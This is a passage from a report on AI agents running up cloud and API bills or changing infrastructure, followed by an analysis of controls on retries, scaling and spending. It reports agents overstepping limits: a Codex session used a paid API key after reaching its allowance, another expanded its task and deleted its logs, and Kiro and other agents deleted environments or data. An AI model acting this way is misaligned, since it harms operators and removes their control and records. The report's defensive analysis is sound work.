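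These results measure speed, but Bai and colleagues do not report how much capacity each system used. ORACL may have been faster partly because it provided more. On the larger application, several copies of the model each managed a group of services, and if they disagreed, the system chose the option that added more resources. This protects users but could worsen overprovisioning. The researchers used 12 GPUs to train and run the model, while the cluster it managed had just 32 virtual processors for applications, so the autoscaler could easily cost more than it saves.

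The model sometimes responded too late, which briefly stalled scaling. Bai and colleagues also did not test the model with incorrect measurements like those in Park's experiment, so good performance under normal monitoring doesn't show that the model would detect a broken disk and refrain from scaling.

Other designs do not give the language model direct control of scaling. In *NimbusGuard* (2026), another learned system proposes each scaling decision, and a language model checks it against logs and policies. Ding and Wang (2026), in *HELIOS*, used a Claude model to write scaling programs in advance. They estimate that asking a model about each of 200 services every five minutes would cost $500 to $1,000 a day, while the machines cost $240 to $520. A finished program takes about ten microseconds per service, and engineers can read and test it before use, which restores some of the predictability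 that an operator loses with a live agent.

Ding and Wang tested 19 of these programs in a simulation that used real workloads and prices. The best program outperformed the alternatives they tried on a combined measure of cost and reliability, but two others caused what they call migration storms. Both tried to save money by moving services off lightly used machines. Nearly all the machines were lightly used, so almost every service qualified to be moved, and the machines it moved to soon counted as lightly used too. The worse program made 2,052 moves among 200 services in two simulated days, and services were unavailable or overloaded 61% of the time. Moving services off lightly used machines is a standard way to save money in a data centre, so an engineer reviewing such a program might well have approved it.

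During both storms, fixed limits allowed no more than 5% of services to move in any five-minute step, and a service that had just moved could not move again for half an hour. Ding and Wang credit these limits with containing the damage. The limits did restrict the number of moves, but a real company would still have suffered a severe outage. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), a research agenda, lists fixed software limits on damage by cloud-managing agents as a critical open problem.

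Ding and Wang also ran their best program with and without its limits. Under normal conditions, removing the limits cut the simulated bill from $731 to $219, and the most important services failed hardly any more often. The researchers then made interruptions ten times as frequent on spot machines, which are cheap because the provider can take them back at short notice. The important services were then unavailable or overloaded 0.17% of the time with the limits and 97.7% of the time without them. The limits included a rule that kept important services off spot machines, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the protection came from restricting the number of moves.

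## Incidents in which AI agents provisioned compute or changed infrastructure

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents in an isolated cluster, where no customer paid for surplus replicas. In May 2026, an agent with access to a real AWS account rented far more capacity than its task needed, and AWS charged its operator $6,531.30. This incident is the best-documented public case of runaway provisioning by an AI agent.

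### The scan of DN42

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), published four days after the case began, describes what happened. DN42 is a network where hobbyists practise the technology that internet providers use, by linking their machines through encrypted connections and exchanging routes. Most of the machines are small rented servers.

On 9 May a user called JertLinc3522 opened a request in DN42's registry. The writer claimed to be "a friendly AI agent" whose operator wanted it to join the network and index it. Its instructions didn't allow it to write code in Git repositories, where DN42 keeps its registrations, so it asked the administrators to register it. The operator had set a deadline for the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire. The volunteers told the agent to read the guide and ask its owner for permission, and it later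 submitted its own registration.

To make the index, the agent planned a port scan, which sends short messages to many addresses to find which services answer. DN42 participants tolerate scans, according to Lan Tian, but whoever runs one usually announces it first, lets others opt out and keeps to a reasonable rate.

The agent had full access to the AWS account. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent chose five m8g.12xlarge machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5 Gbps connection, plus load balancers and Lambda functions. The agent's goal was to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". Together, the five machines could send more than five times that much.

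People on the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have run the scan. DN42's main address range has about 262,000 addresses. At 1,000 messages a second, scanning 100 common ports on each address would take a little over seven hours and use less than one megabit per second. A scan at 20 gigabits per second could have overwhelmed many of the small servers it was meant to index.

A much larger block of IPv6 addresses, fd00::/8, also came up in the discussions. It contains 2^120 addresses, so even at 20 gigabits per second a full scan would take more than a billion trillion years. The agent's machines could not have completed that scan, though they were far more powerful than the first range required.

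The agent described its machines in a template for CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform, and applied the template repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole set each time. Reapplying a template to the same resources normally changes nothing, so the agent presumably gave each copy a new name. InfoQ doesn't explain why the agent kept reapplying the template. If it was reacting to an error, or to machines that were slow to start, it made the same mistake as an autoscaler that requests more replicas before the first ones are ready.

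Meanwhile, people on DN42's chat channel had begun to deliberately mislead the agent. Lan Tian puts these exchanges under the heading "Gaslighting the AI Agent", and one part of them under "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", which is data leaving AWS that the customer pays for. Participants also tried tarpits, which are meant to trap a language model in endless useless text. The agent built a website with notes on how the participants behaved.

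The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and, according to InfoQ, learned of the cost from a charge to their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42 banned the agent and decided that only real people could take part. The operator reportedly concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

A better agent would probably have chosen smaller machines, but if it had full access to the account, any other mistake it made could have cost as much. The operator had given the agent a rule about Git, and the agent asked for help rather than break it. No known rule covered the size or number of machines.

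### Where the $6,531 went

One set of five machines alone can't account for the bill. An m8g.12xlarge has a list price of about $2.15 an hour in AWS's cheaper US regions, so five cost $10.77 an hour, or about $260 a day. Even if they had run from the agent's first message until Lan Tian published the post, they would have cost only about $1,200.

Duplicate sets of machines could explain the rest. For machines alone to cost $6,531 in one day, the agent would have needed to run about 25 sets, or 126 machines with some 6,000 virtual processors. AWS limits how many processors an account can run at once, and a limit that high would be unusual for a hobbyist.

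Outgoing traffic is another possible explanation for the bill. AWS charges about $0.09 per gigabyte at first and less for larger amounts. If the agent ran one set for a day and the rest of the bill was for traffic, it sent roughly 75 terabytes, which would take less than nine hours at 20 gigabits per second. The people who tried to waste the agent's traffic may then have added to the bill, though the scan could also have produced that traffic.

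A mixture of the two is more likely than either extreme, and the load balancers and functions cost something too. InfoQ doesn't break down the bill or say how many copies the agent made. An itemised bill would show whether the main mistake was the size of the machines, the copying or the traffic, and how much a limit on machine size alone would have saved.

The AWS key's expiry would not have stopped the machines, and leaving one set running for a month would cost nearly $7,900.

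### Agents that kept buying

In July 2026 a coding agent reached its subscription limit and found a way to continue, whereas an autoscaler stops adding capacity at its maximum. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026) describes splitting a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and telling each to work until its batch was complete. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which includes a fixed allowance.

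One session used up its allowance, and an on-screen message gave the date when it could continue. Instead of waiting, the agent wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-use API, using a key from the developer's application settings file in the same folder. The scripts could also switch to Google's Gemini models, and both companies charged for calls that day. The OpenAI calls alone cost about $453, for 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens.

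The developer, dev112, had banned the agent from using ChatGPT's website but had not thought to mention the paid API. Claude Code, another coding agent, had always asked before spending money, and dev112 had assumed that all coding agents did. Separate programs that the agent had started made the paid calls, so the agent's own request log contained none of them. The July bill was $812.47, despite a monthly spending limit of $600.

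This is the clearest example of an agent treating a limit as an obstacle to get around. The agent did not break into anything or rent a machine, and the developer wanted the task done. The account is unusually well supported, with an export of the billing data and excerpts from the session. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that API calls from such scripts count as paid use and closed the case without a refund.

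Cross (2026) reports a much larger bill in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*. According to this account, a user asked Codex on 10 July to check part of a product's interface. The agent created 826 further tasks and switched to a more capable model without asking. The tasks extended to servers, sign-in systems, audits and release work, and used an estimated $78,000 worth of tokens. The agent also deleted most of its logs.

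This report needs more caution because Cross doesn't name the user and the figures are hard to reconcile. Just 104 of the tasks recorded 147.9 billion tokens. If the whole $78,000 had paid for those, the price would have been about $0.53 per million tokens, compared with an average of about $7.30 in dev112's case. The counters may have included stored text each time a task reread it, and providers charge much less for those rereads. Most of the logs are gone, so this is hard to check.

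Other agents spent money by repeating something that didn't work. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial company's agent was correcting errors in its accounts when it came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making over 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour, which cost about $3.30 each. It also disrupted live transactions. The company is anonymous, so outsiders can't verify the details, but unlimited retries are a familiar problem.

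In *An Expensive Little Snafu*, artlu describes a smaller case in which the software around the model, rather than the model itself, kept retrying a failed job. artlu had asked an agent to process one large file. When the job failed, artlu found another approach and forgot about the job. Each day, the retries used up the free credits in about half an hour, then ran up charges for failed attempts until the next day. Over about a week, this cost a couple of hundred dollars. The fault was in the retry rule, so a more sensible model would not have helped.

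Automatic payments can keep such a loop going. A Semafor writer had let Codex buy more credit in $5 steps, with no limit on how often. While the writer was travelling with a poor connection, an agent reviewed the same data over and over, and the account kept refilling. With a fixed balance, the loop would have ended when the money ran out.

Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on a computer. The agent fixed it and also signed him up for unrelated AWS services. Posta was not sure what else it had changed. This and the DN42 incident are the only cases here in which an agent obtained cloud services of the kind an autoscaler or engineer would provision.

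### Large bills without a known runaway

A surprisingly large AI bill is not proof of a runaway agent. Finout's *What the Latest AI Cost Disasters Are Teaching FinOps Teams* (2026) describes an AWS customer who ran "a few experiments" in April 2026 with Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models. After 30 days, the charges were $30,141.33 for Bedrock and $675.07 for other AWS services. The customer had also used up $8,026.54 in free credits.

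The cause of the heavy use is unknown. Finout, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, mentions neither a loop nor an agent that created resources. The charges average about $1,000 a day, which would buy around 138 million tokens at the average price dev112 paid. That is a little more than twice what one Codex session used in a day. A loop could have produced such a bill, but so could a few busy sessions without any malfunction, even allowing for the difference in Claude's prices.

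It is clearer why the charges were discovered late. The customer had set AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection to send a warning when spending on a service rose by at least $100 and 40%. The threshold was sensible, but the tool never sent a warning. According to AWS's documentation, it did not monitor Claude on Bedrock, because AWS treated the model as a third-party product sold through its marketplace. AWS (2026) added models sold this way to the tool on 19 August.

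InfoQ describes another case, in which attackers copied permanent access keys from one of a three-person agency's virtual machines and used them to run Claude models on Bedrock. The agency, which normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, received a charge of $14,000 for a single day. It had been experimenting with a chatbot that used Haiku, a cheaper Claude model, and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys allowed access to every model on Bedrock, and AWS had removed a setting that kept models off until a customer enabled them.

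The agency's own software was not at fault, but on the customer's side the case closely resembles DN42. In both, the credentials allowed far more than the task required, and billing data lagged spending by about a day. A provider that sees only a valid key and a stream of requests may not be able to tell a thief from a runaway agent. A more careful agent would have reduced the DN42 bill but could not have prevented the theft.

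A simple misconfiguration can cost more than any of these. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* describes a job at Amazon that ran with the wrong settings for five months before anyone connected it with the cost. Amazon sells tools for controlling such spending, so even a large company that understands cloud billing can fail to notice.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

Agents can also do serious damage without creating anything. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that an AWS service was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to it. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

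Replacing a faulty component is a normal repair. It works well when the replacement starts quickly and the old copy holds nothing important, but not when an environment takes hours to restore. A self-healing program can also wrongly replace components, as Reddit's autoscaler did when it terminated cache servers whose replacements started empty. But such a program can only delete the kinds of component its programmers specified, whereas Kiro could delete anything its permissions covered.

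Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers had not required it. A senior AWS employee described this outage and an earlier one, which reportedly involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer, as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejected this account in a public reply and blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions. It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to examine their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. The Decoder reported that the region was one of AWS's two in mainland China. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the event. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for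 authorization before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

The two sides disagree more about the cause than the facts. Neither side disputes that Kiro chose to delete the environment or that the permissions were too broad. GeekWire describes the underlying question as who, or what, is responsible when something goes wrong. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same mistake, but points out that an AI agent made this one.

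Amazon is right about the permission, since Kiro's decision would have had no effect if the role had not allowed deletion. But the same permission can be riskier when an agent has it, because an engineer who could delete a live environment might never consider doing so to fix a small problem. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither side gave the number of changes made by people and by agents, which a fair comparison would need.

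They also differ over the second incident. Amazon told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error and that the second did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". In its later reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second incident affected only an internal system, but Amazon has not described the incident.

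Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, restoring the check that employees said was missing. The drawback is that a second person has to understand the change and be available to approve it, possibly in the middle of an outage.

Boris Tane has proposed that AI agents should be the first to respond when a system fails and call a person only if they cannot fix it. Tane's company is based on this idea. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) compares the proposal to adding an automatic control system, since operating a service means taking actions to keep it healthy. Hochstein expects strange new incidents because agents are extremely complex software. The comparison fits the Kiro case, in which engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervention, according to the senior employee.

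### Deleted data

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). Nobody could have read an alert and intervened in that time.

In October, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of an upcoming season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, and nobody was supervising it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The deletion erased months of work and kept the show from airing as planned.

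Each agent caused its losses through a single mistaken deletion rather than runaway scaling, so a limit on spending or on the number of machines would not have helped. These losses are also harder to reverse than a bill. AWS reduced the DN42 charge by 71%, and Google waived Milkie Way's $72,000 bill, but a provider can restore a deleted file only if someone has kept a copy.

### What the agent decided and what it was allowed to do

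An agent's decision causes damage only if its permissions allow the action and no other limit stops it. In the cases with enough detail, these were:

| Case | Agent's decision | Permission it held | Missing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 | Rent five very large machines, then duplicate them | Full access to an AWS account | A cap on machine size, number or total cost |
| Codex after its allowance ran out | Continue through a paid API | A key in its working folder | A block on paid calls |
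| Codex with 826 tasks | Expand the job and use a costlier model | Freedom to start tasks and change models | A cap on tasks or tokens |
| Accounting agent | Keep retrying a failed correction | Paid calls and write access to billing databases | A cap on attempts |
| Kiro | Delete and recreate an environment | A role with broader rights than expected | A second person's approval |

Three of the five decisions resemble failures of older automation. The DN42 agent duplicated capacity, the accounting agent retried without stopping, and Kiro replaced something it should have repaired. An autoscaler could not have made the other two, because it cannot look for a second source of payment or treat a request to check a screen as a reason to work on sign-in systems.

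The agents got their permissions in different ways. The DN42 operator deliberately gave its agent access to the whole account. Nobody gave Codex the API key for its task, but Codex could read the file that contained the key. Kiro acted with the permissions of an engineer who had broader access than Amazon expected. An operator who reviews only the credentials issued to an agent would miss both the key in the file and the permissions Kiro inherited.

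The Codex session also shows why the last two columns need to be separate. The developer had limits on the subscription and on monthly spending, but the subscription limit stopped only one way of paying, and the spending limit did not keep the bill below $600. Counting only whether an operator had "a limit" would put this case in the wrong group.

### How few cases there are

Only two of these incidents involved an agent that obtained cloud services through an AWS account, and only the DN42 incident has figures for machines and cost. Five others involved repeated or expanding use of AI models, and three involved deletion. The available evidence doesn't show that the Bedrock bill, the stolen keys or Amazon's misconfigured job were agent failures. These incidents show that runaway provisioning by agents happens, but there are far too few to estimate how often.

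Larger collections count different things. *Token Budgets (2026)* lists 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents exceeded their operators' intended spending, each supported by a quotation from a user or maintainer. Its categories include retries and helper agents that each spend the whole of a shared budget. Most of these overruns were for model use, not rented machines. The list explicitly gives no estimate of how common overruns are, because it includes only cases in which something went wrong. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data protection products, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. These cases cover many kinds of damage besides provisioning.

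Published cases overstate the typical loss, because no one has a reason to write about an agent that rents three servers, uses them and deletes them. The same is probably true of an agent that wastes $40. Nobody knows how many agents hold credentials that let them rent machines, or how many tasks they complete without trouble.

Public reports may also leave out some of the worst incidents. A company can settle a large bill privately with its provider and has good reason not to publicize that an agent deleted its data. Amazon wrote an internal report on the Kiro outage, but the public learned what the agent had done because employees spoke to a newspaper. The DN42 incident became known because the agent bothered a community of network engineers who found it funny and kept their chat logs. If the agent had rented the same machines for a private task, the operator might have been the only person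 outside AWS to hear about it.

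## Controls on retries, load and scaling speed

The accounting agent that made over 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour had no effective limit on how often it could retry. Ordinary cloud software usually limits retries, how much work a service accepts, and how fast an autoscaler can add and remove machines. Only a few of these limits have a good record in real outages, and most can cause trouble if an engineer sets them badly.

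### Backoff and jitter

The simplest control is a pause before each retry. With exponential backoff, the pause doubles after every failure, usually up to a cap. Jitter makes it partly random, so that programs that failed together don't all return together. MongoDB's *Client Backpressure*, a 2026 specification for the software that connects applications to MongoDB databases, uses this formula:

pause = random number from 0 to 1 × min(10,000 ms, 100 ms × 2^n)

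Here n is the retry number. By default there are at most two retries. The first pause averages 100 milliseconds and the second 200.

When the mobile game Pokémon GO launched in 2016, its app retried a failed request once immediately and then at constant intervals, without jitter, according to Google's *Managing Load*. When a shared server restarted, it sent errors to many phones at almost the same moment, and their retries arrived in spikes of up to 20 times the previous worldwide peak. The developer, Niantic, later added jitter and capped exponential backoff, which Google credits with curbing the spikes.

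Backoff spreads requests out but doesn't necessarily reduce their number. In *What is Backoff For?* (2022), Brooker argues that it helps with short overloads, and with long ones only if it reduces the total work. If the database that can handle 300 requests a second receives 280 new ones a second, and they all fail and are retried once, the load rises to 560 a second. If the senders wait 30 seconds before retrying, the load stays at 280 for those 30 seconds and then rises to 560, because new users keep sending requests while the others wait.

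Pausing after failures reduces load when a small group of workers each finish one request before starting the next. If a worker that normally sends one request a second pauses for nine seconds after each failure, it sends about one every ten seconds, and the load falls by 90%.

A provisioning agent often makes one call at a time and reads the result before making the next, so a forced pause slows down everything it does. The pause loses much of its effect if the agent starts scripts or helper agents that send requests in parallel. The software around the model should enforce the pause, because the model may not follow an instruction to wait.

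### Retry budgets

A retry budget limits retries to a share of a program's traffic. Google's *Handling Overload* describes clients that retry only while retries make up less than 10% of their requests, and that attempt each request at most three times.

If users send 1,000 requests a second to a service that rejects nearly all of them, allowing three attempts per request raises the load to almost 3,000 requests a second. The 10% retry budget limits it to about 1,100.

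Google also lets only the layer directly above the overloaded service retry. If that layer gives up, it passes on an error meaning "overloaded; don't retry", so the layers above don't multiply the attempts. An agent's tools could do the same, provided the model receives a message it can act on, because a bare "request failed" may lead it to try again.

Many libraries implement the budget as a token bucket, a counter that retries reduce and successful requests refill. In 2026, AWS announced a version for its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that programs use to call AWS. Each client has 500 tokens. A retry uses 14 tokens after a temporary error and 5 after the service signals the client to slow down. If every call fails, the client can make about 35 retries after temporary errors or 100 after slow-down signals before the library stops retrying. AWS planned to make this version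 the default in November 2026.

A retry budget also blocks retries that would have worked. If a fault makes 30% of calls fail at random, allowing up to three attempts per call would reduce failures to 2.7%. A budget of ten retries per 100 requests would save only about seven of the failed requests, leaving 23% still failing.

Budgets are also less effective when there are many clients. In a simulation for *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022), Brooker divided the same traffic among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients. Each client's bucket started full, and with more clients it drained too slowly, so the result approached that of having no budget. *Retry Budgets* (Oliver, 2016) describes a default in Twitter's Finagle library that let each client retry 20% of its requests plus at least 10 a second. A thousand such clients could always send 10,000 retries a second. Similarly,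 an agent that starts 100 scripts may get 100 new buckets from AWS's library, which together allow 3,500 retries.

### Turning retries off during an overload

Tavori and colleagues go further and argue that retries achieve nothing once a service has been overloaded for some minutes. In their model, requests arrive at rate λ, the service can complete μ of them, and each request gets up to k attempts. During a steady overload, the share of attempts that the service rejects is approximately

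rejected share = (1 − μ/λ)^(1/k)

A request is lost only if all k attempts fail. With capacity μ and demand λ, the probability of this is the rejected share of attempts raised to the power k, which equals 1 − μ/λ and so doesn't depend on k. If demand is twice capacity, half the requests fail whether each gets one attempt or up to three, but allowing three attempts multiplies the load by 2.4. Even if demand is only 10% above capacity, allowing three attempts adds 65% to the load.

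The RetryGuard controller monitors the share of requests that a service rejects. If that share stays above a threshold for a set time, RetryGuard turns off retries to the service but still lets new requests through. It turns retries back on once the share has stayed low.

The researchers tested this on AWS with a program that ran on Lambda and wrote to a DynamoDB database. When traffic rose, Lambda scaled almost at once, but DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes. They compared RetryGuard with three retry rules in AWS's Python library:

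| Retry rule | Retries per request | Requests rejected | Cost relative to RetryGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy (the default) | 2.09 | 19.8% | 10.29 |
| Standard (backoff, jitter) | 1.08 | 19.4% | 3.29 |
| Adaptive (token bucket) | 0.52 | 19.6% | 1.67 |
| RetryGuard | 0.05 | 18.8% | 1.00 |

The rejection rates are almost the same, as the model predicts, so the extra retries mostly increased the bill. In a second test, on Kubernetes, RetryGuard reduced the peak number of replicas from 616 to 209, and average response time fell from 5.17 to 4.02 seconds.

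The results are strong, but they come from tests that RetryGuard's designers set up, with overloads long enough for it to act. Nobody has reported it ending a real outage. It also has to distinguish a long overload from a brief fault. A faster-reacting setting removed over 90% of the unnecessary retries in a light overload but raised rejections under normal load from 1.0% to 5.3%.

### Creation calls that are safe to repeat

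A retry that reads data twice does little harm. A retry that creates a server can leave the customer with two, because an error or a missing reply doesn't prove that the first request failed. To prevent this, the caller can attach a unique identifier to the request. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* calls it a client token. ("Idempotent" means that repeating a request has no further effect.)

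Suppose an agent sends EC2 a request for a machine and includes the token "job-17-worker-1". EC2 creates the machine, but the reply gets lost. If the agent sends the same request with the same token, EC2 reports success without creating a second machine. If the agent keeps the token but asks for a larger machine, EC2 returns an error.

The SDK for ECS, AWS's container service, automatically generates an idempotency token and reuses it for its own retries, according to AWS's *Amazon Elastic Container Service now supports idempotency for task launches* (2023). But if the model stops waiting and runs the command again, that is a new request with a new token. The software around the model should therefore derive the token from the step in the task, so that every attempt at "worker 1" has the same one. The DN42 agent presumably gave each copy of its template a new name, which would have defeated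 this kind of protection.

Reusing a token in another AWS region creates another machine, and in some cases reusing it in another availability zone does too. An agent that responds to an error by trying another region or zone could therefore still create duplicates, so its software would need to keep its own record of what it has already requested.

*Making retries safe with idempotent APIs*, an AWS article, explains that AWS does not treat all identical requests as duplicates because a customer may want two identical machines. An identifier sent with the request, called a token, makes the intention clear. The token also appears in AWS's logs and can be used to label the machine, which makes forgotten machines easier to trace. Tokens are an established safeguard for ordinary software, but there is no known incident in which they stopped a runaway agent, and they would not stop one that deliberately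 asked for fifty different machines.

### Load shedding and throttling

A service can also protect itself by refusing work. In the simplest form of load shedding, a server counts the requests in progress and immediately returns an error to any new request once the count reaches a fixed limit. Throttling limits the rate of requests from a particular client or for a particular kind of work.

Refusing the least important work first helps during overload. Google's systems label each request with one of four importance levels, and an overloaded server rejects the lowest levels first. A batch job that can wait an hour gets a low level by default. An operator could do the same with agents, so that requests from an agent building a test environment are rejected before those from software replacing a failed server.

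Of the controls covered here, these have the best record in real outages. Load shedding helped in over half the recoveries in the survey of metastable failures, and AWS used throttling to restore EC2 in October 2025. During the Pokémon GO overload, engineers limited the traffic that Google's load balancers accepted for the game. Google says this let Niantic restore normal operation and start adding capacity.

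GitHub (2026) used similar measures in three outages in August 2026. On 6 August, engineers throttled some incoming work while they added capacity to overloaded services. On 17 August, a faulty retry rule flooded an authentication service with requests. Engineers blocked the requests that triggered the retries and stopped the load-balancer programs on overloaded machines, and most services recovered immediately. On 26 August, they throttled incoming jobs to relieve a database. Their first limits were slightly too high to protect it, so they adjusted them by hand and then restored traffic gradually.

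Refusing a request also takes work, and an overloaded server can end up spending most of its time on refusals. Google therefore makes clients hold back some requests themselves. Each client counts the requests it attempted in the past two minutes and the number the server accepted, then drops new requests with this probability:

max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))

K is usually 2. If a client attempted 1,000 requests and the server accepted 300, the client drops about 40% of new requests without sending them. Google reports that this works well, but less well for clients that rarely send requests, because they have little recent information about the server.

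These controls can harm users. Haken, an AWS engineer, describes load shedding in InfoQ (2025) as a coarse tool whose effects on customers are "generally indiscriminate". Limits can also stay in place after they stop being useful. In GitHub's outage of 6 August, engineers later had to raise internal rate limits that were slowing the recovery.

Shedding can also distort the measurements that other automation relies on. In Google's example of a fictional online shop in three regions, one region starts rejecting requests. Errors take little processor time, so the load balancer calculates that each request there needs very little. It sends more traffic to that region until it receives 400 requests a second and the other two only 40 each. Google's remedy is to count every error as heavy use. It also advises engineers to set the scaling threshold below the shedding threshold. Otherwise, shedding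 may keep processor use so low that the autoscaler never adds the capacity users need.

Cloud providers throttle requests to protect their control planes, but throttling doesn't cap a customer's spending. An agent limited to one new machine a minute can still create 1,440 in a day.

### Weaknesses of circuit breakers

A circuit breaker blocks calls to a service once too many have failed. In the simple version described in *Napkin Problem 11*, the breaker "opens" after a few failures, and for 15 seconds every call fails immediately without reaching the service. The breaker then lets one call through. If that call succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise, the breaker opens again.

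The accounting agent's calls cost about $3.30 each, so a circuit breaker that stopped it after five failed corrections would have limited the bill to about $16.50 instead of $50,000.

There is less evidence from real outages for circuit breakers than for throttling. GitHub had no automatic breaker on 26 August and only planned to add one. Slack put breakers into the system that coordinates its software builds and deployments, where they postpone or refuse jobs if other systems are struggling. Slack says this made its developers more productive. Slack's system is a useful precedent for agents because its breakers act on whole jobs as well as on single network requests.

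Setting a circuit breaker's threshold is difficult. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022), Brooker describes a database split into three parts by the first letter of each record. If the part for A to H is overloaded and traffic is otherwise even, a third of all calls fail. A breaker with a 50% threshold never opens, so the overload continues, while one with a 30% threshold opens and cuts off the two healthy parts as well. Modern systems are built so that one part can fail alone, and a breaker may turn such a partial failure into a complete one.

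A separate breaker for each part would avoid this, but the client usually doesn't know how the service is divided. Cloud regions and zones are easier to separate because the caller can see them. A single breaker for all creation calls could let one failing zone stop an agent from launching machines in healthy ones, but if each zone has its own breaker, the agent gets a new allowance of failures every time it switches zones. An operator probably needs both, with a higher threshold for the overall breaker.

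Small samples make breakers unreliable. In Brooker's simulation with 100 clients, breakers began to open at about half the intended failure rate because each one used only its own client's few calls. If an agent's breaker opens after three failures in ten calls, and 10% of calls normally fail, it will open needlessly in about 7% of groups of ten calls.

Breakers can also cause a second overload when they close. If 1,000 clients lose a service at the same moment and all wait exactly 15 seconds, the service receives 1,000 trial calls at once. If it answers them, all the normal traffic returns together, perhaps while the service's caches are still empty. Random waiting times and a gradual return of traffic help. RetryGuard brought retries back gradually in its Kubernetes test, as GitHub's engineers did when they raised their throttles in steps.

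The IEEE Computer Society points out that a circuit breaker that blocks all requests can prolong an outage, because the struggling service may still be able to handle some of them. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* says that a breaker gives a system two modes of behaviour, which makes it harder to test. AWS prefers token buckets for this reason. Another option is a breaker that blocks only retries, as in an older mode of AWS's Java SDK.

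A breaker may depend on the system that is failing. The AWS version of RetryGuard read its measurements from CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, and acted by changing other services' settings. During AWS's December 2021 outage, congestion cut off monitoring data. A breaker built this way might not have detected the problem, or might have been unable to act. A breaker that counts its own failed calls avoids this problem, but it has no data on other clients. For a provisioning agent, the cautious choice is to block new machines whenever measurements are missing.

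Against runaway provisioning, the most serious weakness of a circuit breaker that counts errors is that the calls may all succeed. The DN42 agent got the machines it asked for, so such a breaker might never have opened. The breaker would have had to count new machines, for example by stopping the agent after ten in an hour until a person approved more. It should also group calls by purpose, since an agent can change the machine type or rewrite a command after every failure.

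### Maximum counts and scaling speed

A maximum replica count stopped the growth in Buildkite's September outage. Google also recommends a maximum in case a bug makes a program use processor time without doing any work. Without a maximum, the autoscaler would keep adding replicas until it used up the available quota.

A limit that is too low causes the shortage it is meant to prevent. GitHub's outage of 17 August began when traffic reached a new peak and a networking component hit its limit on simultaneous requests without scaling up. The limit has to be above the highest real demand and below what shared databases and networks can handle. If no limit meets both conditions, the shared databases or networks need more capacity first.

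Limits on speed prevent a different error. Take the service with 10 replicas that needs 20, whose new replicas take 40 seconds to start. An autoscaler that checked every 15 seconds ordered 80 before the first batch was ready. Two settings in Kubernetes would prevent this:

- A rate limit could allow the service to double only once a minute. The autoscaler would order 20 replicas immediately and could not order more until they had started.
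- A 60-second stabilization window for scaling up makes the autoscaler use the lowest recommendation from the past minute. It would wait about a minute, order 20, and disregard the higher recommendations that followed, because 20 would still be the lowest.

Either period should be longer than the start-up time. The rate limit is better here because the first replicas arrive a minute sooner, but the window is better at ignoring spikes of only a few seconds.

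Both are slow in a real surge. If the service suddenly needed 160 replicas, Kubernetes' default limit would let it double every 15 seconds and have them all running in about a minute and a half. Doubling once a minute would take over three and a half minutes.

RetryGuard's Kubernetes test shows that slow scaling can increase surplus capacity. One service had a 60-second window, while the services that called it scaled faster. When the slower service fell behind, its callers retried, and the autoscaler counted the retries as demand. With retries disabled, the service peaked at about a third of the size it reached with them enabled. Buildkite lengthened its window after the September outage, but it also made other changes.

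For an agent, the equivalent rule is to create one batch, wait until it is running, and measure the result before creating another. A speed limit gives people time to notice a mistake but does not cap the total number of machines. With a limit of five machines an hour, the DN42 agent could still have created 120 in a day.

### Limits on removal and spare capacity

Automation that removes machines needs a limit on how many it can remove in a given period. Before each removal, the software counts how many it has removed in, say, the past half-hour, and stops if that number has reached a fixed share of the total. Ding and Wang credited such a cap with containing damage in their simulation. Reddit built one after its autoscaler terminated healthy servers, and AWS promised one for load balancers after its October 2025 outage. None of them has reported a real incident that the cap stopped.

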